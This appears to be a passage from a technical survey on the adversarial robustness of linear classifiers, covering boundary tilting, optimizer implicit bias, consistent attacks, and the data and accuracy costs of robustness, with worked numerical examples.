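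Fitting a few odd examples can tilt the boundary a long way. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, so that no rule could have an error rate below 2.5%. With suitable regularization, an SVM's boundary tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and its boundary tilted by about 87 degrees. The boundary's average distance to the data was then about a twentieth of the maximum. The perturbations that fooled this SVM were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

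For SVMs trained on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularization, the tilt ranged from about 4 degrees at the strongest level to 83 degrees at the weakest. At 83 degrees, the average distance to the boundary is an eighth of what it would be with no tilt. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so some tilt is useful, because the line between the class means isn't the best direction for telling the digits apart. As regularization weakened further, the tilt increased and training error fell close to zero, but test error rose. The weights also moved into low-variance directions and began to look like noise.

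Goodfellow and colleagues saw no trace of a 3 or a 7 in their perturbation of these digits, but Tanay and Griffin saw the average 3 minus the average 7, as expected from a classifier with little tilt. They argued that a linear classifier's failure under large, interpretable changes does little to explain why deep networks fail under invisible ones.

The effect of weight decay depends on the coordinates used, however. Tanay and Griffin repeated the digit experiment after whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. In a direction that had low variance before whitening, a large change in the rescaled data is a tiny change in the original pixels, and weight decay no longer discourages relying on that direction. The SVM's test error was only 1.5%, but its tilt was almost exactly 90 degrees, and a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough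 to change its prediction. That figure is extreme because rounding errors had left minute variance in directions that should have had none. With a milder step that normalizes each pixel separately, the test error was 1.2% and the tilt about 86 degrees.

For neural networks, the evidence that weight decay helps is weak. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten digits with two levels of weight decay. The higher level reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger perturbations that made more sense to a person. They judged the perturbations from one image of each digit. They report that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

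### Which separating boundary does training find?

In high dimensions, infinitely many boundaries often separate the training data perfectly, but gradient descent on the unregularized logistic loss tends toward a particular one. Once every training input is on its correct side, the loss can still fall as w gets longer, so w grows without limit. The remaining loss then comes almost entirely from the inputs closest to the boundary. As *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) recounts, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to the separator with the largest L2 margin on the training set, which is the one a hard-margin SVM would find. This tendency is called the implicit bias of gradient descent because no term in the loss specifies it.

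This guarantee may not provide much robustness, because it concerns the closest training input, and one bad label can make the largest available margin tiny. Suppose class +1 sits at (1, 0) and class −1 at (−1, 0), and we add a single input at (−1.5, 0.1) with the label +1. This input tilts the separator with the largest L2 margin by 87.7 degrees and leaves it 0.04 from the ordinary inputs of both classes. A rule that misclassified the added input could stay at a distance of 1 from the ordinary ones.

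The choice of norm can matter just as much, even with perfect labels. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines two known results. The first is that, on separable data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of the training inputs is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm, among those that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The second is that different training methods minimize different norms of the weights. Gradient descent therefore finds the best separator against L2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, finds the best one against L-infinity attacks. Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, finds the best one against L1 attacks, which limit the total size of all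 changes to the input.

To see how far apart these can be, suppose every input is y times the vector (1, 0.01, …, 0.01), which has one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones. All three methods, when started at zero, classify every input correctly.

| Training method | Direction of the weights | L-infinity margin | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
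| Gradient descent | (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |

Gradient descent finds a classifier with the largest possible L2 margin, but its L-infinity margin is one-fiftieth that of the classifier coordinate descent finds on the same data. An attacker can fool the gradient descent classifier by changing every coordinate by slightly more than 0.02, which barely affects the strong coordinate.

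Faghri and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on synthetic data with more coordinates than training examples, and the gap between methods grew with the ratio of coordinates to examples. A very small explicit penalty on the matching norm also worked. They concluded that linear models are "not inherently weak". That seems right, but their guarantee covers only perturbations of the training inputs and doesn't ensure robustness on new ones.

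Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied how classifiers perform on new inputs after adversarial training, which replaces each training input with its worst perturbation within the budget. For separable linear problems, they proved that among the classifiers that correctly classify every allowed perturbation of the training inputs, gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest L2 norm and coordinate descent to the one with the smallest L1 norm. This difference disappears only when the budget is the largest that any linear classifier could handle correctly.

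Their simulations used L-infinity attacks. When every coordinate mattered to the true rule, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. But if the true rule uses many coordinates and each input has only a few that are nonzero, then in their theory, a small L2 norm is better than a small L1 norm, even against L-infinity attacks.

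The model's parameterization also affects robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight with a difference of two squares, u² − v². The model can still represent the same linear rules, but gradient descent on u and v tends toward a small L1 norm because larger values of u or v receive proportionally larger updates. This improved robust generalization in the simulations, much as coordinate descent did.

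For neural networks, the best training method is harder to predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent averaged 4.11 percentage points higher on test images over three runs. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

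Most deep networks are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that on separable linear problems Adam behaves like sign descent and maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight. Papers on optimizers often call this the L-infinity margin, after the norm of the weights, but it measures protection against L1 attacks. In the table, the classifier that maximizes this margin has the worst protection against L-infinity attacks.

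However, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam converges to the largest L2 margin instead if it processes one example at a time. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that the learning rate also matters. They proved that for linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, no fixed norm of the weights describes where Adam ends up. Where it ends up depends on the path training takes, including its starting point.

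### How far the two accounts conflict

Tanay and Griffin are right that high dimension alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, as their tasks with enlarged digits and half-white images show. But their formula is also consistent with the dot-product account. The average L2 distance to the boundary is half the gap between the class means, multiplied by cos θ, which shrinks as the boundary tilts. When a task consists of many weak features, the gap is already small compared with the length of a typical input, and removing the tilt can't widen it. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the learned rule tilts by only about 18 degrees, which reduces its margin by 5%.

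For the SVM that Fawzi and colleagues trained on 4s and 5s, a rough comparison shows that the closeness of the class means and the tilt of the boundary are both needed to explain why the boundary is so near the images. A flexible boundary halfway between each image and its nearest neighbor in the other class would be about 0.36 from the images on average. Half the gap between the class means was 0.14, and the SVM's measured distance was 0.08, which implies a tilt of at least 55 degrees or so. The closeness of the means therefore reduced the distance by a factor of about 2.6, and the tilt reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

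The tilt angle also measures only L2 robustness. The gradient descent rule in the table is the nearest centroid classifier and has no tilt, yet an L-infinity attacker can defeat it by changing each coordinate by just over 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing that kind of attacker, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of norm.

For deep networks, the best evidence that the boundary's position matters comes from comparing networks with the same input dimension. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured L2 distances from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the boundaries of several networks. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. Dimension can't explain these differences, but they fit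 an earlier conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. However, Paiton and colleagues didn't measure the variance of the data in the directions they found.

Their results also show the limits of treating boundaries as flat. After finding the nearest boundary point, they searched for another in a perpendicular direction, and repeated this for dozens of mutually perpendicular directions. With ten classes and flat boundaries, at most nine of these directions could lead to a boundary, because the rest would run parallel to every boundary. In the networks, the boundary was still close after 50 directions and its distance grew only slowly, so a single tilt angle can't describe it.

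## How often can a learned linear classifier be fooled without changing the true class?

The attack on the ideal rule in the two-class Gaussian model moved inputs all the way into the other class. A learned linear classifier also has errors in its weights, which an attacker may be able to exploit without moving the input any closer to the other class.

*On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025; published at ICML 2026) calculates how often a learned linear classifier can be fooled without changing the true class. The paper assumes that the true class depends on a linear score, w*·x, where w* is a list of true weights. The learned classifier has different weights, w, and neither rule has a bias term. A consistent attack is a perturbation within the budget that flips the learned classifier's answer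 but leaves the true score exactly unchanged. The paper calls every other attack inconsistent.

### The part of the weights that an attacker can use

A perturbation δ changes the true score by w*·δ, so a consistent attack must be orthogonal to w*. We can split w into a part parallel to w* and a part, w⊥, orthogonal to it. The parallel part contributes nothing to w·δ, so the attack can change the learned score only through w⊥. If w points in the same direction as w*, then w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget.

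Let θ be the angle between w and w*. The length of w⊥ is ‖w‖ sin θ, and the best L2 attack of length ε moves along w⊥, shifting the learned score by ε‖w‖ sin θ. This shift has to exceed |w·x| to flip the answer, so the length of the smallest consistent attack is the ordinary L2 margin divided by sin θ. At 20 degrees, it is 2.9 times as long as the smallest unrestricted attack.

For other norms, the attacker's limit follows from Hölder's inequality. Since w*·δ = 0, we can subtract any multiple of w* from w without changing w·δ. The inequality then gives |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w − μw*‖* for every number μ, and the smallest of these bounds is the one that matters. A standard result in convex analysis shows that the attacker can reach it. Ignoring exact ties, a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

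ε · min over μ of ‖w − μw*‖* ≥ |w·x|

Under L-infinity, requiring the attacker to preserve the true score can leave the size of the smallest attack unchanged. Suppose w* = (1, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the learned classifier gives the second coordinate no weight. The input (0.5, 2) has a true score of 2.5 and a learned score of 0.5. Moving it to (−0.1, 2.6) keeps the true score at 2.5 and makes the learned score negative. Even without the requirement, the attacker would have to change the first coordinate by more than 0.5, and an equal change to the second coordinate does not increase the L-infinity distance. It does increase the L2 distance, so the smallest L2 attack grows from 0.5 to 0.71.

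### A rule that is 20 degrees off

If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the learned score is Gaussian too, with a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The existence condition then becomes a statement about a single Gaussian variable. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, we get

P(a consistent attack exists) = 2Φ(ε · min over μ of ‖w − μw*‖* / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1

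For L2 attacks on standard Gaussian inputs, this simplifies to 2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1. With θ = 20° and ε = 3, ε sin θ is 1.03 and the probability is about 70%. If perturbations that change the true class also count, the factor sin θ disappears and the probability is 2Φ(3) − 1, or 99.7%. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has a length of 100, so a perturbation of length 3 is small by comparison.

These probabilities include inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, where flipping the answer would correct it. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore supplement robust error with two measures:

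- Consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the worst perturbation within the budget that preserves the true score. It includes inputs that were wrong from the start.
- Consistent boundary error is the share it gets right at first and wrong after such a perturbation.

Consistent robust error is the sum of standard error and consistent boundary error. The table shows these errors alongside robust error for standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and an L2 budget of 3. Standard error is θ/180° here because the two rules disagree only on inputs between their boundaries.

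| Angle between w and w* | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 34.2% | 39.8% | 99.7% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 58.4% | 69.5% | 99.7% |
| 40° | 22.2% | 72.4% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| 60° | 33.3% | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Robust error is useless for comparing these classifiers, because nearly every input is within a distance of 3 of the true boundary and even the true rule has a robust error of 99.7%. Consistent robust error does distinguish them. Consistent boundary error falls as the angle between the learned and true boundaries grows from 40 to 60 degrees, even though the classifier is getting worse, because there are fewer correctly classified inputs left to attack.

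### Dimension, variance and the attack norm

At a fixed angle θ, the share of inputs that allow a consistent attack, 2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1, depends on the number of dimensions d only if the budget ε is set relative to the typical length of an input, which grows with √d. At an angle of 20 degrees, a budget of 3% of that length allows a consistent attack on 8% of inputs in 100 dimensions, 70% in 10,000 and practically all in a million. With such a budget, the share approaches 100% as the dimension grows, for any fixed angle above zero. This comparison does not hold the training set constant, because keeping the angle fixed takes more data in higher dimensions.

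When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the direction of the learner's error matters as well as its size. Suppose w is 60 degrees off w* and the L2 budget is 1. If the variance is 1 in every direction, the standard error is 33% and a consistent attack exists for 61% of inputs. If the variance is 1 along w* but 0.01 in all other directions, the standard error falls to 5.5%, while the share of inputs open to a consistent attack rises to 91%. This is the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, and here it produces attacks that don't change the true score. Vilucchio and colleagues prove a general version for variances that follow a power law, showing that of two rules at the same angle to w*, the one whose error lies in the directions of lower variance is more vulnerable.

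Whether an L2 or L-infinity attacker succeeds more often depends on how we match their budgets. At the same ε, an L-infinity attacker is at least as strong as an L2 attacker, because every perturbation with an L2 length of ε changes each coordinate by at most ε. But in 10,000 dimensions, an L-infinity budget of 0.03 is a fairer match for an L2 budget of 3, since changing every coordinate by 0.03 gives a perturbation of L2 length 3. With budgets matched this way, if both w* and the learner's error are spread over the coordinates like random Gaussian numbers, the L-infinity attacker succeeds on 59% of inputs at 20 degrees, compared with 70% for the L2 attacker.

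The L-infinity attacker succeeds far less often when the weights are sparse. If w* uses one coordinate and w uses that coordinate plus one wrong one, again with a 20-degree angle between them, the L-infinity attacker succeeds on 0.8% of inputs. The L2 attacker still succeeds on 70%, and the standard error is still 11.1%.

### Limited data or a poor estimator?

A learner can end up 20 degrees off because the data doesn't determine w* any better, or because the training method wastes some of the data. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, the labels contain no noise, and the learner simply averages y·x over n examples. The average has a component of √(2/π) along w* and random errors with a total length of about √(d/n), so

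tan θ = √(πd / 2n)

With 120,000 examples, averaging gives a θ of about 20 degrees. A classical calculation from statistical physics shows that when n is many times d, the best possible method has a standard error of about 0.44d/n. For 120,000 examples that is 3.7%, or an angle of 6.6 degrees. At an L2 budget of 3, a consistent attack then exists for 27% of inputs, compared with 70% for averaging. The shortage of data therefore accounts for 27 percentage points, and the other 43 arise because averaging is a poor estimator for this task. Averaging would need about ten times as many examples to get as close to w* as the best method.

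Fitting the training data perfectly doesn't guarantee a good estimator either. In 2021 Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues showed that linear models that fit the data perfectly can lose robustness even when every label is correct. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, point out that this result covers particular estimators, and that others might fit the data perfectly and be more robust.

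Vilucchio and colleagues derived exact formulas for trained classifiers in the limit where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, and the formulas matched simulations with 500 dimensions. Robust error and both consistent measures fall as the number of examples per dimension increases. With very little data, robust error and consistent robust error are almost equal, because w is nearly orthogonal to w* and having to preserve the true score barely weakens an attack. With more data, consistent robust error falls faster than robust error, because better weights can remove the attacks that exploit the learner's errors but can't move the true boundary away from the inputs.

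The analysis also covers adversarial training. The existence condition suggests that adversarial training could help by turning w toward w* or by shrinking the part of w that a consistent attacker can use. The learner can't shrink that part directly because it doesn't know w*, but penalizing the dual norm of w limits how large that part can be.

For L2 attacks on standard Gaussian inputs, consistent robust error depends only on the angle between the learned and true classifiers, so adversarial training can reduce it only if it also reduces standard error. Under L-infinity attacks, adversarial training can reduce consistent robust error without reducing standard error, because two classifiers at the same angle from the true one can differ enormously in robustness, as the sparse example shows. A penalty on the L1 norm favors the sparse classifier, which helps only if the true classifier is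 also sparse.

### More features than the task needs

A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable numbers than the task or the data require. Vilucchio and colleagues study this with a model in which the true score depends on d hidden coordinates and the learner sees p features instead. When p is larger than d, each of the first d features is a noisy copy of one hidden coordinate, and the rest are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden coordinates.

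The extra features can make attacks harder without making the classifier right more often. If the learner puts weight on pure noise, the score tends to be larger in absolute value, so the attacker must shift it further to flip the answer but can't influence the noise features.

Adversarial training was tuned separately for each case, and p was increased relative to the number of examples. Robust error and consistent boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly, while consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more data. The two consistent measures can move in opposite directions because standard error was falling. The classifier got more inputs right, which left more correct answers for an attacker to overturn, but it made fewer mistakes in total. No single ratio of features to hidden coordinates was best for every amount of data.

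Both trends reverse when p is vastly larger than n, so consistent robust error rises with each further feature and consistent boundary error falls. Subtracting one limiting formula from the other shows that standard error approaches 50% here, which means the classifier is close to guessing. Consistent boundary error then falls for the same reason as in the last row of the table. The reversal therefore matters little for useful classifiers. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest, however, that it may help explain why experiments on large networks disagree about whether size helps or hurts robustness. A simpler possible explanation is that the experiments measured different errors.

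To test whether the result depends on the learner being linear, they trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on data from the same model. The data had 1,000 hidden coordinates and between 1,000 and 16,000 features. As the number of features increased, robust error and consistent boundary error rose and consistent robust error fell, as in the linear theory.

The tests also used images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and of sandals and ankle boots. Consistent boundary error again rose with overparameterization, but consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. The labels came from a linear classifier fitted to random features of the images, not from people, because measuring a consistent attack requires a known w*. The tests therefore relax the assumption of Gaussian inputs but keep the assumption that the true classifier is linear.

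Of the two assumptions, the Gaussian one is probably less serious. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, a 2024 companion paper, cites work in which simple Gaussian models often reproduce the behavior of linear methods on real datasets, because a sum over many coordinates depends little on each coordinate's exact distribution. The assumption that a linear function determines the true class is much harder to defend for photographs. The overparameterized model also corresponds to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and never trained, so it can't describe how deep networks learn features.

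### How strict is "unchanged"?

Requiring the true score to stay exactly the same excludes many attacks that preserve the class. For example, if an attacker lowers an input's true score from 5 to 4, the input still belongs to class +1, but the attack is not consistent. Petersen and Zech's definition only requires the true class to stay the same. Under this definition, they prove that moving an input in the direction opposite to w produces an adversarial example if the input's distance from the true boundary is greater than the length of the move times cos θ (for θ below 90 degrees).

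This straight attack works on about 50% of inputs for the rule that is 20 degrees off, with an L2 budget of 3. An attacker who can choose any direction that preserves the true class succeeds on 88%. The corresponding consistent boundary error is 58%, so the strict definition excludes about a third of this attacker's successes.

The looser definition has the opposite problem. If w is only 1 degree off w*, consistent boundary error is under 4%, but an attacker who only has to preserve the class still succeeds on 99% of inputs. The attacker pushes an input nearly to the true boundary and stops in the thin wedge where the two rules disagree. The input keeps its class, but its true score is so close to zero that a person might well call it ambiguous. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are lower bounds on vulnerability to class-preserving attacks, and propose allowing the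 true score to change by a small fixed amount. The right amount depends on when a person would start to doubt the label, which can't be determined from the geometry of the two rules.

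## Does robustness cost more data, some accuracy or a more complex model?

Depending on the task, robustness can require more data, some loss of accuracy or a more complex model. Such a drawback comes from the data if even the best classifier of any kind has it, and from the model class if only linear classifiers do.

### More data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many samples a learner needs in the two-class Gaussian model. In its version, the mean vector has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about 1 or −1. The learner doesn't know these means. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

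One sample is enough for high accuracy. The learner multiplies the sample by its label and uses the result as the weights. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 5, each weight is the true mean plus an error about five times as large. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms. The average score of a new input is 3.9 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is more than 99.99% accurate.

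An L-infinity attacker's power depends on the L1 norm of the weights, where the errors add up instead of cancelling. They make that norm about five times as large as it would be with the true means. Changing each coordinate by at most 0.25, a twentieth of its noise, reduces the classifier's accuracy to about half. Weights equal to the true means would still classify practically every input correctly under the same attack, so a robust classifier exists and the learner only lacks the data to find it.

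If the learner averages n samples and the true means are themselves random draws from a standard Gaussian, the average score after the attack, measured in standard deviations, is about

(√d/σ) · (1/√(1 + σ²/n) − ε√(2/π))

The table uses this formula with σ = d^(1/4)/2 and a budget of 0.25.

| Coordinates | Noise per coordinate | Samples for 99% accuracy | Samples for 99% accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
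| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 117 |

The gap is modest at ordinary dimensions but keeps growing as the dimension d increases. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed budget ε up to ¼, averaging needs a number of samples proportional to ε²√d. They also proved that every learning method, linear or not, has a robust error close to 50% with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d samples.

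The proof of the second result uses a single perturbation per class. After a few samples, the learner's best estimate of the mean vector has only small coordinates, because the noise is so large. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. If every coordinate of the estimate is within the attacker's budget, a learner that knows only those samples can't tell the two perturbed classes apart. Any learner therefore needs extra samples to be robust on this data, but how many is less certain. With 100 million coordinates, the proof rules out success with 4 samples, while averaging needs 117.

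More samples help here because the true means are larger than the budget, unlike in the earlier example with means of 0.03 and a budget of 0.06.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gives matching upper and lower bounds without treating the means as random. The bounds depend on an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the noise with the separation left between the class means after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. A computationally efficient method achieves these bounds, so robust classification of Gaussian classes is limited by data rather than computing power.

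A result from the same year seems to contradict Schmidt's. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It determines how many samples guarantee that training error is close to error on new data, whatever the distribution. For linear classifiers it is d + 1. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that it stays d + 1 when an attacker can perturb each input within a budget ε in any of the usual norms. If we scale the weights to have a dual norm of 1, an input is robustly correct when y(w·x + b) exceeds ε instead of zero. The rule still has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can't produce more patterns of mistakes.

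The two results are compatible. A guarantee based on the VC dimension must hold for the hardest distribution and requires at least on the order of d samples, which is 100 million in the last row of the table. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning needs far fewer samples than that, and the saving is smaller for robust learning. Cullina and colleagues also compare the learner with the best robust linear classifier, which may itself perform poorly. Their result depends on linearity, as they constructed another class of rules whose VC dimension is 1 without an attacker and at least d with one.

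*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) argues that the VC dimension can't explain why robust learning is hard in practice, because it depends on the number of parameters but not on the size of the weights. The paper instead uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can match random labels on the training inputs. The lower this complexity is, the closer training error has to be to error on new data.

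Suppose the learner considers every w whose p-norm is at most W. An L-infinity attacker lowers the score of every training example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. When the labels are random, this amount is multiplied by the average of n random signs, which is typically about 1/√n. The attack therefore adds a term of order ε/√n times the largest L1 norm in the class. If the class limits the L2 norm of the weights, the largest L1 norm is W√d, and the added term is proportional to εW√(d/n). If the class limits the L1 norm, the added term is proportional to εW/√n, which does not depend on the dimension d. Yin and colleagues proved that these terms are correct up to a constant factor.

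*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to attacks measured in any r-norm. If the weights are bounded in p-norm, the dimension d enters through the factor d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), but only when that exponent is positive. Ordinary weight decay therefore avoids the factor under L2 attacks, while only an L1 penalty avoids it under L-infinity attacks. For L-infinity attacks on 10,000 coordinates, the factor with weight decay is 100, and the learner would need 10,000 times as many samples to offset it.

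As before, though, an L1 penalty only helps if a good rule is sparse. A rule that spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 coordinates needs a W 100 times larger, which cancels the benefit. The L1 penalty did help when Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits.

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, it was about 87% accurate without an attack but only 47% with one. In their experiments on house-number photographs, with more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. These results, from 2018 networks, are consistent with a shortage of data, but they don't show that more data would have closed the gap.

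### Some accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which high robustness requires giving up some ordinary accuracy, even with unlimited data. The first coordinate of each input equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are only weakly predictive, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of α has robust accuracy of at most α · p/(1 − p) under an L-infinity budget of 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of inputs under attack.

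The attacker leaves the first coordinate alone and shifts the weak ones until they look like the other class. Consider an input of class +1 whose first coordinate is correct. After the attack, it looks exactly like an ordinary input of class −1 whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier gives both inputs the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. An accurate classifier gets most of these ordinary inputs right, so it gets most of the attacked ones wrong. The factor of 19 arises because the first coordinate is correct for 95% of inputs and wrong for 5%. The argument also applies to nonlinear classifiers.

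Exact results for Gaussian classes show how the trade-off depends on the budget. Suppose one strong coordinate has mean 2y and 10,000 weak ones have mean 0.03y, all with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule uses the means as weights. Its average score is 4 + 9 = 13, with a standard deviation of √13, so it is right 99.98% of the time. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can lower the score by 0.06 × 302 = 18.1, which reduces accuracy to about 8%. A rule that uses only the strong coordinate is right 97.7% of the time on ordinary inputs and 97.4% under the same attack.

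If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, no classifier is more robust than a linear one with the right weights. For weights w, the average score under attack is at most the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε), where μᵢ is the mean of coordinate i. To maximize this relative to the length of w, we move each mean toward zero by ε and use the result as the weight, or use zero if the mean is smaller than ε in size. A nonlinear classifier can't do better, because the attacker can move the two class means toward each other by ε in every coordinate, or until they meet. These weights are optimal for the two Gaussian distributions that result.

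| Budget | Most accurate rule, under attack | Most robust rule, ordinary inputs | Most robust rule, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 0.03 | 86.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.06 | 8% | 97.7% | 97.4% |

Up to an attack budget of 0.02, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The drop then grows steeply to 2.3 points at 0.03, where the attacker can cancel the weak coordinates completely. The trade-off comes from mixing strong and weak features. When every coordinate has the same mean and noise, subtracting ε from each mean doesn't change the direction of the weights, so the most accurate rule is also the most robust.

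Under L2 attacks, a mixture of strong and weak means causes no trade-off if every coordinate has the same noise and the classes are equally common, but unequal noise does cause one. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the exact rule for equally common Gaussian classes with mean vectors ±μ and covariance Σ. The most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and the most robust ones are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack budget. Adding τI is equivalent to assuming extra noise in every direction, which has the most effect where the real noise is low.

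For example, we can replace the 10,000 weak coordinates with a single one that has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate rule has weights of (2, 300) and is again right 99.98% of the time. An L2 budget of 0.06 again reduces its accuracy to about 8%. In Kumano's formula, τ is about 0.027, which lowers the second weight from 300 to about 1.1. The resulting rule is 97.8% accurate on ordinary inputs and 97.4% accurate under attack. This is boundary tilting again, but here removing the tilt makes the rule less accurate on ordinary inputs.

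*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust rules for two and three Gaussian classes that need not be equally common, and finds that the trade-off grows as the classes become less balanced. Suppose the input is a single coordinate with mean 2y and a noise level of 1, and 90% of inputs belong to class +1. The most accurate threshold is −0.55. With an attack budget of 1, the most robust threshold is −1.10, because the attack makes the coordinate less informative and the best rule therefore depends more on which class is common. Moving the threshold raises accuracy under attack from 91.3% to 93.0% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1%. The loss is confined to the rare class, whose ordinary accuracy falls from 93% to 82%. If the classes were equally common, both thresholds would be zero.

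Also in 2020, Adel Javanmard, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Hamed Hassani derived exact trade-off curves for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, both for the best possible estimator and for adversarial training with limited data. Limited data can produce a trade-off where none is necessary. In 2019, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a single rule is best for both ordinary accuracy and robustness, as Hayes (2020) recounts in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*. Adding unlabelled data to the training set made the models less vulnerable.

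A drop in accuracy on real images therefore doesn't prove that a trade-off is inherent in the data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy on MNIST when training examples were scarce, but lowered it when they used the full training sets of three image collections. They attribute the loss to features like the weak coordinates, an idea that others later tested directly on images.

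### What adversarial training does to a linear model

Ordinary training won't find the robust rule in Tsipras and colleagues' task. They proved that if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, an SVM that minimizes its usual loss is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under an attack with a budget of 2η. An SVM that minimizes the loss on perturbed inputs has an accuracy of p with or without an attack, for any budget below 1. Both results assume unlimited data, so the difference comes entirely from the training objective.

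For L2 attacks on linear regression, adversarial training works much like an adjustable form of weight decay. If the prediction error on an example is e, an attack with budget r raises the squared loss from ½e² to ½(|e| + r‖w‖)². The expanded loss adds an ordinary weight-decay term, ½r²‖w‖², and a second penalty, r|e|‖w‖, that grows with the size of the error.

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) worked out how stochastic gradient descent behaves on this loss when the dimension is large and every step uses a fresh sample. The error evolves, up to constant factors that don't depend on dimension, as it would in least squares with a learning rate and a weight-decay penalty that change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem, which is least squares with a fixed L2 penalty.

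Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the most robust weights, although one can for ordinary least squares with noiseless labels. In ordinary training, the errors go to zero as the weights approach the solution, so the updates shrink too. Under attack, even the true weights leave an error of r‖w‖ on every example, so the updates never shrink to zero and can overshoot.

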